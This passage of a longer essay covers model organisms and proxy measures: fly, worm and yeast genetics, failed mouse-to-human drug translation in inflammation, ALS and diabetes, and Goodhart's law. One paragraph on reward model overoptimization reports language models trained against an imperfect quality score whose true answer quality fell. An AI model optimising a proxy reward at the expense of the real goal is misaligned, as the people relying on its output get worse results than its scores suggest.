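The eye-colour gene's location on the X chromosome explains these numbers. A female fly has two X chromosomes, one from each parent, and a male has a single X from his mother. Each mother in the second cross carried one red version of the gene and one white. Her sons had an even chance of getting either, while her daughters always got a red version from their father. Morgan also mated the white-eyed male with his own red-eyed daughters. About half of their female offspring were white-eyed, as expected if a female needs the white version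 from both parents to have white eyes.

His student Calvin Bridges then studied the rare flies that broke the pattern. He predicted that their mothers had passed on the wrong number of X chromosomes and confirmed this under a microscope.

Colour blindness in people follows the same pattern, mostly affecting the sons of women who can see colours normally. In 1911 Morgan's colleague Edmund Wilson concluded that the gene for it was on the human X chromosome. Another of Morgan's students, Alfred Sturtevant, worked out how to map genes. Paired chromosomes swap pieces before they pass into eggs or sperm, and a swap is more likely to separate two genes that lie far apart. The distance between two genes can therefore be worked out from the share of offspring in which they separate. In 1983 geneticists used this method to trace the gene for Huntington's disease to human chromosome 4.

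The details transferred to humans less well than the principle did. A fly with two X chromosomes and a Y is female, but a person with the same set is male, because the human Y carries a gene that starts male development and the fly's Y does not.

### Cell death in worms and people

John Sulston, Robert Horvitz and their colleagues watched worms grow under the microscope and recorded every cell division. The worm makes 1,090 body cells, and the same 131 die in every animal. Horvitz wanted to know which genes caused these deaths. Dying cells are hard to study because neighbouring cells quickly swallow the remains, so he and his student Hilary Ellis started with a mutant strain that couldn't clear away its dead cells. They exposed these worms to a chemical that causes mutations and looked for descendants with no dead cells. In 1986 they reported that almost all of the 131 cells survived if either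 of two genes, *ced-3* or *ced-4*, was broken. The group later found a third gene, *ced-9*, that protects cells from dying.

Cancer researchers had meanwhile found a human gene, *BCL2*, that is overactive in some lymphomas and keeps cells alive when they should die. In 1992 David Vaux, Irving Weissman and Stuart Kim put the human gene into worms, and fewer of the worms' cells died. Horvitz's group found that *ced-9* resembles *BCL2* and that *ced-3* resembles the genes for a family of human enzymes that take dying cells apart. Venetoclax, a drug that blocks the BCL2 protein so that leukaemia cells can die, went on sale in the United States in 2016.

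However, worms without *ced-3* live fairly normally with their extra cells, whereas mice without one of the related genes die young with overgrown brains.

### The human gene that rescued a yeast

The most direct test of transfer used an even simpler organism. Paul Nurse, a British geneticist, studied fission yeast, a single-celled fungus. He had found that it needs a gene called *cdc2* both to start copying its DNA and to divide. People and yeast last had a common ancestor more than a billion years ago, so nobody could assume that human cells had such a gene. Lee and Nurse (1987), in *Complementation used to clone a human homologue*, described how they looked for one:

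1. They took yeast with a faulty *cdc2* gene that works at a moderate temperature but fails when the yeast is warmed, so that the cells stop dividing.
2. They inserted copies of many different human genes, so that each yeast cell took up one or a few.
3. They warmed the yeast, and nearly all the cells stopped dividing.
4. They picked out the few colonies that kept growing and read the human gene inside them.

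The protein this gene encodes is very similar to the yeast's own, with about 63% of its amino acids identical. Lee and Nurse chose the gene because it kept yeast alive, not because of this similarity.

The experiment is good evidence because it could easily have failed. *CDK2*, a human gene whose protein is 65% identical to that of human *cdc2*, can replace the equivalent gene in baker's yeast. But it couldn't rescue fission yeast under conditions in which human *cdc2* did. A biologist who relied on sequence similarity alone would have expected both genes to work.

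The rescue shows that the human protein can do the yeast protein's job, but not that it does this job in people. Other researchers tested that by injecting antibodies against the protein into mammalian cells, which then failed to divide.

Biologists often cite the *cdc2* story, so it matters how typical it is. In 2015 a group at the University of Texas at Austin took 414 genes that baker's yeast needs to survive and that have clear human counterparts, and replaced them one at a time with the human versions. The human gene kept the yeast alive in 47% of cases, and genes in the same pathway tended to succeed or fail together. So the swap failed about half the time even for essential genes, where shared ancestry gives the best reason to expect it to work. However, a human gene that fails in yeast may still do the same job in people.

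### The dispute over inflamed mice

Laboratories use mice for the same reasons that Morgan used flies. *Experimental Models and Their Applicability in Inflammation Studies*, a 2025 review, lists among the advantages of mice their short lives, pregnancies of about three weeks and similarity to humans. But medical researchers usually want to know whether a mouse made ill on purpose responds as a patient does, which is harder to establish than whether two species share a gene.

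Inflammation in critically ill patients is the best-known case in which mice seem to be poor stand-ins for humans. Researchers had tested drugs to block it in nearly 150 clinical trials, and every one failed. Seok, Warren and colleagues (2013), in *Genomic responses in mouse models poorly mimic human inflammatory diseases*, investigated whether reliance on mice could explain the failures. They measured gene activity in white blood cells from 167 people with severe injuries, 244 with burns, and four healthy volunteers who had received a small dose of endotoxin, a bacterial poison. They compared 4,918 genes whose activity changed in these people with the matching genes in mice that had been injured, burned or given endotoxin.

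| Comparison | R² | Genes that changed in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Human burns and human injuries | 0.91 | 97% |
| Human endotoxin and human injuries or burns | 0.47 | 88% |
| Any human condition and any mouse model | 0.09 at most | 47–63% |

Half the genes would change in the same direction in mice and humans by chance alone, so the mouse results predicted the human ones barely better than guessing. Gene activity returned to normal within four days in the mice but took between one and six months in many patients. Mice also tolerate endotoxin far better than humans do. The lethal dose for most mouse strains is 5 to 25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, whereas 0.00003 milligrams per kilogram has sent a person into shock.

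A year later, Takao and Miyakawa (2014) reached the opposite conclusion from the same data in *Genomic responses in mouse models greatly mimic human inflammatory diseases*. According to a press release of the same title, carried by Medical Xpress (2014), Seok's team had found correlations (R, not R²) of 0.14 to 0.28 between human burns and the mouse models, with 55% to 61% of genes changing in the same direction; Takao and Miyakawa's corresponding figures were 0.36 to 0.59 and 77% to 93%. The neurologist Ulrich Dirnagl, in his 2014 blog post *Pick one*, quoted them as saying the earlier result was "purely a result of the inappropriately biased methodologies they used".

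Seok and his co-authors had counted every gene that changed in patients, whether or not it changed in mice, while Takao and Miyakawa had counted only genes that changed in both. Suppose that 1,000 genes change in patients, and that only 200 of them respond in mice, 170 in the same direction as in people. The other 800 vary at random in mice, so about 400 of them will change in the same direction as in people by chance. Counting all the genes gives 570 matches out of 1,000, or 57%, while counting only those that respond in both species gives 170 out of 200, or 85%. Both figures are correct, and both fall within the ranges that the two teams reported.

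The 200 genes are a reasonable starting point for someone looking for mechanisms that mice and people share. But Takao and Miyakawa could select them only because they already had data from patients. A researcher who has studied only mice doesn't know which of the mouse's responses will also occur in people. Seok and colleagues had come closer to that position by starting from the genes that changed in mice, and the correlations involving mice still reached an R² of only 0.22.

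Weidner, Steinfath and colleagues (2016) analysed the data a third way in *Defining the optimal animal model for translational research*. They compared whole pathways, which are groups of genes that work together, so they didn't have to choose which single genes to keep. Pathway activity matched significantly in 96% of the comparisons between two human conditions and 57% of those between a human condition and a mouse model. Mice with *Staphylococcus* infections or a punctured bowel resembled most of the patients well. Mice that received endotoxin by mouth, or *Streptococcus* through the windpipe, did not resemble them at all. When the team applied Takao and Miyakawa's method to more of the data, 121 of 137 comparisons came out as significant, so that method is little help in choosing a mouse model.

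The third analysis is the most useful because it identifies which mice to use, but none of the three tested whether a drug that helps mice also helps people. Weidner and colleagues pointed to one group of immune receptors, the Toll-like receptors, as a shared pathway and a promising target for treating sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to infection. Eritoran, a drug that blocks one of these receptors, had already failed to reduce deaths in a trial of nearly 2,000 patients with severe sepsis, reported in 2013. Mice and people can respond to a disease with the same genes and still respond differently to a treatment. Similarly, the CD4 count predicted which HIV patients would fall ill better than it predicted which drugs would keep them well.

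Seok's team noted that its results did not apply to other uses of mice, according to Harvard Medical School's *Of Men, Not Mice*, and Shaw Warren told Harvard Magazine (2013) that mice had been valuable for studying particular genes and mechanisms. *Inflammatory findings on species extrapolations*, a commentary from the same year, went further than the evidence. It asserts that there is no reason to expect a better correlation in any other field, although immune responses are among the things that differ most between mice and humans.

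### ALS drugs that worked in small studies

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) kills the nerve cells that control movement, and most patients die within a few years. Mutations in the *SOD1* gene cause about 3% of cases. The standard mouse for ALS research carries about 23 copies of a mutant human *SOD1* gene, becomes paralysed, and dies at about 134 days. By 2008, at least 50 publications had described treatments that made these mice live longer, but only riluzole had helped patients, extending their lives by perhaps two months.

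The ALS Therapy Development Institute, a non-profit laboratory in Massachusetts, tested more than 70 drugs in 18,000 of these mice and found no significant effect from any of them. In *Design, power, and interpretation of studies in the standard murine model*, Scott, Kranz and colleagues (2008) reported that the institute's researchers repeated the best-known experiments with larger groups. Each group had equal numbers of males and females, and every mouse on a drug had a sibling of the same sex in the untreated group.

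| Drug | Published gain in lifespan | Mice in the published study (untreated, treated) | Lifespan in the repeat, untreated | Lifespan in the repeat, treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHI-P131 | 49% | 24, 28 | 133.9 days | 136.4 days |
| Celecoxib | 25% | 27, 28 | 129.8 days | 130.5 days |
| Sodium phenylbutyrate | 22% | 20, 20 | 132.6 days | 132.4 days |
| Creatine | 20% | 12, 12 | 126.0 days | 126.9 days |
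| Thalidomide | 16% | 10, 12 | 134.5 days | 131.9 days |
| Minocycline | 16% | 7, 7 | 135.7 days | 134.9 days |
| Ceftriaxone | 11% | 20, 20 | 128.0 days | 129.3 days |
| Riluzole | 10% | 8, 8 | 132.3 days | 134.9 days |

The institute's records of 5,429 mice help explain how so many useless drugs could look good. About 87% of the mice died of the disease, at an average of 134 days with a spread of 10 days. Another 10% died of something else, such as an infection, at around 100 days, and 2.6% had lost copies of the mutant gene and lived to about 195 days. Combining the three groups nearly doubles the spread, to about 19 days. If a laboratory gave a useless drug to ten such mice and compared them with ten others, the treated group would live at least 5% longer about 22% of the time. Leaving out the mice that didn't die of the disease reduces this to about 7%, and using 24 mice in each group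 reduces it to 1%. These estimates assume that mice die independently, but siblings tend to die at similar ages, so a useless drug would look good more often in a study that happened to put one litter in the treated group.

Journals rarely published the failures. *Experimental Design and Data Analysis Issues Contribute to Inconsistent Results*, a review of 105 ALS articles, found that 100 reported a significant main result and 99 gave no calculation of how many animals they needed. If 20 laboratories each test a useless drug and only the four with encouraging results publish, readers see only the four successes.

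These errors harmed patients. After several encouraging mouse studies, doctors gave 412 people with ALS either minocycline or a placebo. In 2007 they reported that those on the drug had declined about 25% faster.

Alzforum, a news site for researchers, concluded that scientists who explain such failures by saying "mice just aren't humans" may be overlooking badly run experiments. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that the mouse is a good model. In the careful repeats, minocycline didn't help the mice, which matched its failure in patients, but mice that responded to no drug at all would have given the same result. The mice also didn't respond to riluzole, the one drug on the list known to help people.

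A drug that clearly works against ALS in both mice and humans would be better evidence. In 2008 Italian researchers reported that lithium worked in both. Gill, Kidd and colleagues (2009) repeated the mouse experiment in *No Benefit from Chronic Lithium Dosing*, with 27 or 28 mice in each group, and found no benefit. Later trials in patients found none either.

Tofersen, which reduces production of the SOD1 protein, has come closest. Drugs of this kind lengthened the lives of mice and rats with a mutant *SOD1* gene. The FDA gave tofersen accelerated approval in 2023 for people whose ALS comes from *SOD1* mutations, because it lowered a marker of nerve damage in their blood. The main trial had missed its clinical goal after 28 weeks, though patients who started the drug earlier seemed to do better in a longer follow-up. These patients have the same faulty gene as the mouse, but the mouse may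 be a model of a different disease from the one that the other 97% of people with ALS have.

### Type 1 diabetes and the streetlight

In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells in the pancreas that make insulin. Since 1980 researchers have relied on the NOD (nonobese diabetic) mouse, a strain in which most females develop a similar disease on their own. By the end of the 1990s researchers had published more than a hundred ways to prevent or delay the disease in these mice. According to *Thinking bedside at the bench* (Reed and Herold, 2015), some of these treatments delayed the disease in some patients, but none cured it. Insulin injections and nicotinamide, a form of vitamin B3, both protected mice but failed in large trials among the relatives of people with diabetes.

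If most treatments work in mice, success in mice is only weak evidence that a treatment will help people. Suppose that five of 100 treatments would help people, and that all five work in mice. If 57 of the other 95 also work in mice, a treatment that works in mice has a five in 62 chance of helping people, or 8%, up from 5% before the test. If only ten of the other 95 worked in mice, the chance would be one in three. The mice are also inbred, so testing a drug on 50 of them is a little like testing it on 50 copies of one patient.

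Battaglia and Atkinson (2015), in *The Streetlight Effect in Type 1 Diabetes*, applied the joke about the drunk to their own field. They wrote that nearly a century after the discovery of insulin, researchers had found neither the underlying cause of the disease nor a cure. They described pressure from funders and impatient patients, increased competition for money, and growing doubts about animal models and the reproducibility of published results. Such pressure favors quick results, which researchers can get faster from mice than from patients.

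Studying the human pancreas is much harder, because it lies deep in the abdomen and leaks digestive juices when cut. Norwegian doctors who took samples from newly diagnosed patients stopped after six because of complications. Since 2007 a network that Atkinson leads has made the organ easier to study by collecting it from donors who had died with diabetes or at risk of it. These organs showed that the immune attack in people is much sparser than in NOD mice, where immune cells crowd around the insulin-making tissue.

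The mouse did contribute to one treatment. In 1994 researchers in Paris reversed diabetes in NOD mice with an antibody against CD3, a protein on the T cells that carry out the attack. Kevan Herold and his colleagues later gave teplizumab, an antibody against human CD3, to high-risk relatives of patients. Those who received it went a median of about four years before developing diabetes, compared with two years on placebo. The FDA approved the drug in 2022 to delay the disease.

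### When an inference across species is sound

Evolution explains much of the difference between *cdc2* and the failed drugs. A mutation that seriously damages cell division usually kills the organism, so natural selection has kept that machinery much the same for a billion years. The immune system has to keep changing because germs change, and mice and people have been exposed to different germs. Bing Ren, a senior author of a 2014 comparison of the two species, told UC San Diego that the differences in how their genes are regulated cluster in areas such as the immune system.

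Lee and Nurse also asked a narrower question, whether one human protein could do one job. A drug trial measures a drug's combined effects on the whole body, in people who vary in age and ancestry and take other medicines. Mouse experiments can predict those combined effects only if mice match people on every important effect, including the harmful ones.

Bolker, who had warned about fast-developing species, distinguished in 2009 between two uses of a model. An exemplary model shows how a larger group it belongs to works, as yeast does for organisms whose cells have a nucleus. A surrogate model stands in for a particular target, as a mouse with ALS does for a patient. Marcel Weber, a philosopher of biology, argued in 2005 that finding the same mechanism in distant relatives can support an inference about the larger group. If two distantly related yeasts use the same gene to control division,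 their common ancestor probably did too, and so may its other descendants. Shared ancestry gives much less support to a surrogate, because the mouse's illness often has a different cause from the patient's.

Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks argued in *Brute Science* (1996) that animals are useful for suggesting hypotheses about people but can't reliably predict how people will respond to drugs, because evolution has changed how the parts of the body interact in each species. Their critics reply that some predictions succeed, as with teplizumab. But this reply is weaker if researchers can tell which predictions are right only after testing them in people.

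The philosopher Daniel Steel called this problem the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). To apply results from mice to people, researchers have to know that the two species are alike in the relevant respects, but if they knew that much about people, they might not need the mice. Steel proposed comparing the species only at the steps in the causal mechanism where they are likely to differ and where a difference would change the result. If those steps match, researchers can rely on the animal for the rest.

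TGN1412 shows how hard it is to choose the right step to compare between species. In March 2006, six healthy volunteers in London received this antibody, which activates T cells, at one five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had tolerated. All six became critically ill within a day. Before the trial, the developers had found that the part of the receptor the antibody binds to is identical in monkeys and people, but they had not compared which cells carry the receptor. Later researchers found that an important group of human T cells carries it, while the equivalent cells in the monkeys have lost it.

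### Regulators and the alternatives to animals

In December 2022 Congress removed a 1938 requirement that companies test new drugs on animals before trying them in people. Companies may now submit other evidence, such as tests on human cells or computer models. In April 2025 the FDA published a plan to make animal studies the exception within three to five years, beginning with antibodies. Antibodies are a sensible place to start because companies design them to bind human proteins, so an animal may react quite differently. In November 2025 the British government set dates for replacing particular animal tests.

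Tissue chips, small devices in which human cells grow in channels with fluid flowing past them, are among the leading alternatives to animals. Francis Collins, then director of the US National Institutes of Health, promoted them after Seok's paper appeared. A chip is also a proxy. A liver chip, for example, contains a few kinds of liver cell without the rest of the body, so researchers have to check it against people just as they do a mouse. In 2022 scientists at Emulate, a company that makes such chips, tested 27 drugs whose effects on the human liver doctors already knew. The chips flagged 87% of the drugs that had harmed patients' livers and none of the safe ones. Comparing chips with known effects in people is the right kind of check, but the set of drugs was small and the company was testing its own product. Many of the harmful drugs had reached patients because animal tests had missed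 the danger, so the study can't show whether chips would beat animals on a typical new drug.

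## When a measurable proxy helps and when it does harm

Laboratories can measure HIV in a patient's blood, and a portable recorder can count extra heartbeats. Both numbers predict who will die. Suppressing the virus kept patients alive, but drugs that suppressed the extra beats killed some of the people who took them. We therefore can't distinguish useful proxies from harmful ones by how easy they are to measure or how strongly they correlate with the outcome. The table compares the seven cases on features that might distinguish them. Biology has two rows because simple organisms and mice had such different track records.

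| Case | Target | Proxy | Did anyone check the link? | Time until an error showed | Pressure to improve the number | Neglected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body counts | A South Vietnamese government that could survive | Enemy dead | Pentagon analysts did, in 1967 | About two years | Strong, on officers | Who started the fights; villagers' loyalties | Inflated counts; civilians reported as enemies |
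| Hamlet ratings | Government control of the countryside | Advisers' monthly grades | Only whether observers agreed | About a year, until the Tet Offensive | Little sign of it in 1967 | Loyalty; refugees | No warning of Tet; bombing guided by ratings helped the Viet Cong |
| Heart-rhythm drugs | Survival after a heart attack | Fewer extra heartbeats | Not before the drugs were on sale | Ten months, once a trial began | Strong, commercial | Harm by other routes | 8.3% died, against 3.5% on placebo |
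| HIV drugs | Health and survival | Virus in the blood | Yes, across several kinds of drug | Under a year | Strong, commercial | Slow side effects | A good guide to which drugs work |
| Cancer and Alzheimer's drugs | Longer or better lives | Tumour size, delayed progression, amyloid | Often late, and often with another proxy | Several years | Strong, commercial | Survival; quality of life | A few large benefits, many unknown |
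| Macroeconomic models | The real economy, including crises | Models without banks | Only in calm years | Until 2008 | Weak | Lending, debt and bank runs | Good forecasts in calm years, bad ones in the crisis |
| Flies, worms and yeast | How human cells work | The same processes in simple organisms | Yes, with human genes | Soon, in laboratory tests | Weak | Differences between species | Discoveries that held for people |
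| Mice with human diseases | Drugs that help patients | Drugs that help mice | Mostly in trials on patients | Years | Moderate, from publishing | The patients' own disease | Most of the drugs failed |

No single column in the table separates the successes from the failures. The best evidence for what matters comes from pairs of cases that differ in only one or two respects. Because the table has only eight hand-picked cases, it can support a rule of thumb but can't prove one.

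### Acting on the cause

In both the HIV and the extra-heartbeat cases, the measurement identified the patients most likely to die, companies profited by improving it, and doctors could count the deaths. The most likely reason the outcomes differed is that HIV causes AIDS, whereas the extra heartbeats mostly did not cause the deaths and may only have been a sign of a damaged heart.

Prentice's criteria are meant to detect this kind of problem, but *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for people writing up trials, calls them conceptually important but "of limited usefulness in practice". The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed three plainer questions, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists:

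- Might the treatment harm patients by a route that doesn't pass through the surrogate?
- Might something else cause both the surrogate and the outcome?
- Might the treatment change the surrogate in some people, while the surrogate affects the outcome only in others?

A cautious cardiologist in 1987 would have had to answer "possibly" to all three questions. The easiest danger to overlook is that a drug may improve the proxy in different patients from those at risk. Suppose extra beats kill only patients with badly damaged hearts, and a drug suppresses them only in patients with mild damage. If 75 of 100 patients have mild damage, the recorder shows 75 successes, but the drug saves nobody. In the real trial, the patients whose extra beats the drugs failed to suppress did have more extensive heart disease.

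### Checking the target soon

The heart-rhythm trial exposed a bad mistake within ten months. The hamlet ratings had no independent standard to check them against. Good evidence that the bombing guided by the ratings had strengthened the Viet Cong first appeared almost four decades after the rating system shut down.

Frequent checks help only if they cover the conditions that people care about. Economists could compare their models with the real economy every quarter, and for 15 years the results were reassuring because nothing drastic happened. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, describes a related failure called "extremal Goodhart", in which strong optimisation pushes a system out of the range where the proxy and the goal go together. The economic models broke down in a similar way when the economy left its usual range, although nobody had pushed it out on purpose.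 *Embedded Agency* describes such failures as hard to anticipate because the change can be sudden.

### Rewards for a higher number

The body count and the hamlet ratings came from the same war and largely from the same army. Officers who reported few enemy dead risked their careers. The advisers who rated hamlets reported little such pressure, and Pool's team found no sign that they had inflated their grades. This evidence comes partly from the advisers themselves, but the contrast suggests that career pressure caused much of the distortion in the body count.

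Rewarding people for improving a proxy isn't enough to ruin it. Companies stood to earn a great deal from HIV drugs that lowered viral load, but viral load remained a good measure because the practical way to lower it was to suppress the virus. An officer, by contrast, could raise a body count by writing down a larger number. For a proxy to remain useful, nobody who gains from a better number can have an easy way to improve it without improving the target.

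### Picking the highest score

A proxy can also give poor results when no one is gaming it. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, which gets you a tall team but probably not the best one. How much you lose depends on how closely the proxy tracks the target.

Suppose a company has 100 candidate drugs. Their true effects on survival average zero and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two months. The company can't see the true effects, so it scores each drug, and each score equals the true effect plus a random error that also follows a bell curve. It then picks the drug with the highest score.

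The highest of 100 scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation between score and true effect is ρ, the top-scoring drug's true effect is on average ρ × 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. That is about five months of extra life if the correlation is 1, 4.5 months if it is 0.9, and 1.5 months if it is 0.3.

| Drugs to choose from | Perfect score | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.9, but one score in 100 is a gross error |
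|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 months | 2.8 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 5.8 | 1.9 | 0.0 |

So even a poor proxy is better than picking at random, and choosing from more drugs helps. The danger is in mistaking the score for the drug's true effect. At a correlation of 0.3, the winning drug's score averages nearly 17 months, but its true effect averages 1.5. At 0.9, the averages are 5.6 and 4.5. Someone who knows the correlation can discount the score to match.

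In the last column, the only change is that one score in 100 comes from a fault that produces a reading far above any valid score, whatever the drug does. With ten drugs, there is a 90% chance that none of the scores is faulty. With 1,000, the top score is almost certainly faulty, so the company in effect picks a drug at random and does worse than it would by testing only ten.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ the error, and study the correlation between M and G among the options with the highest M. If G and ξ are both normally distributed, this correlation falls to zero extremely slowly. If very large errors are common enough, it can turn negative, and then raising the measure further harms the goal.

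For errors with such long tails, they suggest a rough limit of selecting no smaller a share of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1). At a correlation (ρ) of 0.9, that is about the top half, and at 0.99 the top 14%. Picking the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. At 0.3 the formula gives more than 100%, so no amount of selection is safe. This is far more pessimistic than the bell-curve columns in the table. People who use a proxy seldom know which kind of error they have, but they can at least ask how wrong a single score could be. There is a limit to how badly a laboratory can misread a blood sample, but a unit could claim almost any number of dead, and the most inflated claims would have gone to the top of a commander's list.

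A weakening correlation between a proxy and its goal is only a first warning, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), and people should also watch the goal itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) did this by training language models to score well on an imperfect measure of answer quality and then checking the answers with a better measure. Beyond some point the better score fell, whereas it would have kept rising if the imperfect measure had contained only normally distributed noise.

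### Keeping some effort on the target

The doctors running the Concorde trial kept counting illnesses and deaths, so they found out that the CD4 count was misleading. A few macroeconomists, such as Borio and Lowe, also studied the target, but most of the field kept using models without banks.

*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple game to show that effort can shift away from the target even when everybody behaves sensibly. In each of two rounds, five people choose among five projects. Each project has a 20% chance of being worth 15 and a 10% chance of being worth 6, and is otherwise worth nothing. People who choose the same project all receive its full value.

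If nobody knows any project's value at the start, the players spread out and each earns 3.6 on average in the first round. By the second round they know all five values, so everyone takes the best project and earns about 11.0 on average, for a total of 14.6.

Now suppose the players learn at the start that one project is worth 6. A player who chooses it twice earns 12. A player who tries an unknown project alone earns 3.6 on average in the first round. In the second round, that player earns 15 with a probability of 20% and otherwise returns to the 6, which averages 7.8 and brings the total to 11.4. So everyone chooses the 6 twice, nobody finds a 15, and they all end up worse off than if they had known nothing.

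In a laboratory version with 180 participants, revealing a medium-value option cut the group's earnings by about 5% and its chance of finding the best option by 56%. Revealing a poor option made no significant difference.

The same economists then studied the search for disease genes. Tangier disease, a rare cholesterol disorder, had a moderately promising gene by 1982. That gene drew researchers' attention, and they didn't find the responsible one until 1999. Gardner syndrome, which causes growths in the colon, had only weak leads, so researchers searched widely and found its gene in 1991. Across thousands of diseases, those with a moderately promising gene before 2000 were 16 percentage points less likely to see a later breakthrough than those with only poor leads.

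Poor leads could have been more common in diseases that were easier to solve for other reasons. To address this, the economists used the fact that scientists study a human gene earlier if mice share it, because mouse experiments are cheaper. Their result held up. However, their measure of a gene's promise counts supporting publications, so it partly reflects how popular the gene was. The effect weakens when latecomers to a project earn much less than the first to arrive, so it shouldn't appear in every field.

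### Splitting effort under a deadline

How much effort should stay on the target? Imagine ten teams that can work on either a central problem or a tractable one. Each team on the tractable problem has a 10% chance a year of solving it, and there is a 30% chance that the solution also works for the central problem. Each team on the central problem has a 0.5% chance a year of solving it directly. If k teams work on the tractable problem for t years, the chance of solving the central problem one way or the other is

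1 − [1 − 0.3 × (1 − 0.9^(k×t))] × 0.995^((10−k)×t)

The part in square brackets is the chance that the tractable problem doesn't help, and the last part is the chance that every direct attempt fails.

| Teams on the tractable problem | Teams on the central problem | One year | Five years | Fifty years | No deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 20% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 6 | 13% | 37% | 84% | 100% |
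| 0 | 10 | 5% | 22% | 92% | 100% |

With one year left, all ten teams should work on the tractable problem. With five years, the best split is four teams on the tractable problem and six on the central one. With fifty, one team on the tractable problem is enough. If there is no deadline, the only serious mistake is assigning no teams to the central problem, because more work on the tractable one can never raise the chance of success above 30%.

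The numbers are invented, and the answer depends heavily on the chance of transfer. If that chance is 5% instead of 30%, the best five-year plan puts every team on the central problem. The calculation also assumes that teams never switch problems. Real teams could move to the central problem once someone had solved the tractable one, which is a reason to put more of them on the tractable one early.

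### Testing whether results transfer

The chance of transfer matters so much that it is worth measuring. Lee and Nurse tested for transfer in a dish, by putting human genes into yeast. ALS researchers didn't learn that minocycline's success in mice failed to transfer to people until patients on the drug declined faster.

A good test of whether a proxy's results transfer to the target uses a few cases in which people already know the right answer for the target, as the test of liver chips did. Riluzole could have been one such case for the ALS mice.

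### Building night-vision goggles

In 4gravitons' *In Defense of the Streetlight*, a physicist defends working where the light is good even if the keys are elsewhere. Many physicists study universes curved the opposite way from ours, or theories they know to be false, because the mathematics is easier. The physicist points out that scientists, unlike the drunk, build technology. Someone who needs night-vision goggles to search a dark park should assemble them under the streetlight, where they won't lose the screws, and then take them to the park.

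According to this argument, easy work can be justified by the tools it produces, even if its answers don't transfer. For example, Morgan's group invented a gene-mapping method for fruit flies that geneticists later used on people. The body count produced no comparable tool, because getting better at counting bodies would not have helped the army learn whom the villagers supported.

The physicist admits that goggles tested only under a streetlight may not work in the dark, where whoever has to fix them can't see what they are doing, but replies that this person will at least know how to build goggles. That knowledge helps if the goggles need adjusting, but much less if working in the dark requires a different device.

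A shorter deadline also means that tools must help more to justify the time spent building them. In the five-year example above, ten teams working directly on the central problem had a 22% chance of solving it. If they spend the first two years building tools, each team's yearly chance must then rise from 0.5% to more than 0.83% to make up for the lost time. With a fifty-year deadline, a rise to about 0.52% would be enough.

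A reader of the blog pointed out that some questions don't depend on the unrealistic part of the model. For example, physicists can safely use a model of the universe with the wrong curvature to study local events, but not to study the shape or fate of the whole universe.

### Steps that nobody can measure beforehand

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, two AI researchers, would object to much of this advice because it assumes that people can recognise progress towards the target. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011), they wrote that ambitious objectives "do not illuminate a path to themselves". The steps that lead to a great discovery often look nothing like it. *[Book Review] Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, a review of their later book, gives the example that someone who set out to build a computer a thousand years ago would probably not have started with vacuum tubes.

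Lehman and Stanley's best-known evidence comes from simulated robots in a maze with dead ends close to the exit. One program repeatedly bred the robots that finished nearest the exit. Another ignored the exit and bred the robots that finished somewhere no robot had finished before. *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) reports that the first program solved the maze in three of 40 runs and the second in 39. Breeding robots at random solved it in four, so choosing the robots nearest the exit worked no better than choosing at random.

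Lehman and Stanley had designed the maze to punish robots for heading towards the exit, but the novelty program also did better on 360 randomly generated mazes. But when they opened the outer walls of the original maze, the novelty program solved it in only five runs out of 100, compared with two for the program that measured distance. Robots could now reach endless new places outside without learning anything about the maze. Lehman and Stanley call novelty a proxy for the stepping stones, and it was a good one only while the walls kept new places connected to the route out. The program also needed an independent test of the target, because it had to check each robot against the exit to detect when the maze was solved.

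Their argument is stronger against demanding visible progress at every step. A funder who had insisted that Brenner's worm project show yearly progress towards explaining behaviour might have cut off the work on cell death. This supports leaving some people free to explore, but it doesn't justify trusting a bad measure. Lehman later co-wrote *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the surprising things AI systems do. It concludes that well-scoped objectives can speed up scientific discovery when people combine them with rigorous verification and human judgment.

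### Cases that fit the conditions badly

Amyloid seemed to meet the most important condition, since genetic evidence put it on the causal path to Alzheimer's disease, yet drugs aimed at it failed for two decades. A cause can matter at one stage of a disease and not at another, so a proxy has to be on the causal path at the time when someone intervenes.

The leukaemia drug imatinib succeeded although nobody had first checked whether it lengthened lives. A benefit that large can make up for a proxy that nobody has properly tested, but people usually learn how large a benefit is only by measuring the outcome the proxy stands for.

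In 1967, the war of attrition continued even though McNamara believed his analysts' evidence against it. This shows a different gap in the conditions, which describe when people can find out that a proxy is misleading them but not whether they will act on what they learn.

Morgan's fly research is the hardest case for these conditions. In 1910 nobody had tested whether heredity worked the same way in flies and humans, and his group didn't study people. He met few of the conditions at the time, though his successors later met most of them. A committee that applied the conditions strictly would have turned him down.

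## Hindsight and survivorship in the choice of cases

A committee that turned Morgan down in 1910 would look foolish today because we know what his fly research led to. Knowing the outcome also makes the commanders in Vietnam and the cardiologists of the 1980s look careless. Hindsight weakens arguments from famous cases by making outcomes seem easier to foresee than they were. Choosing cases by how they ended also weakens these arguments, because it leaves out cases that looked much the same at the start but ended differently.

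### Fischhoff's experiments

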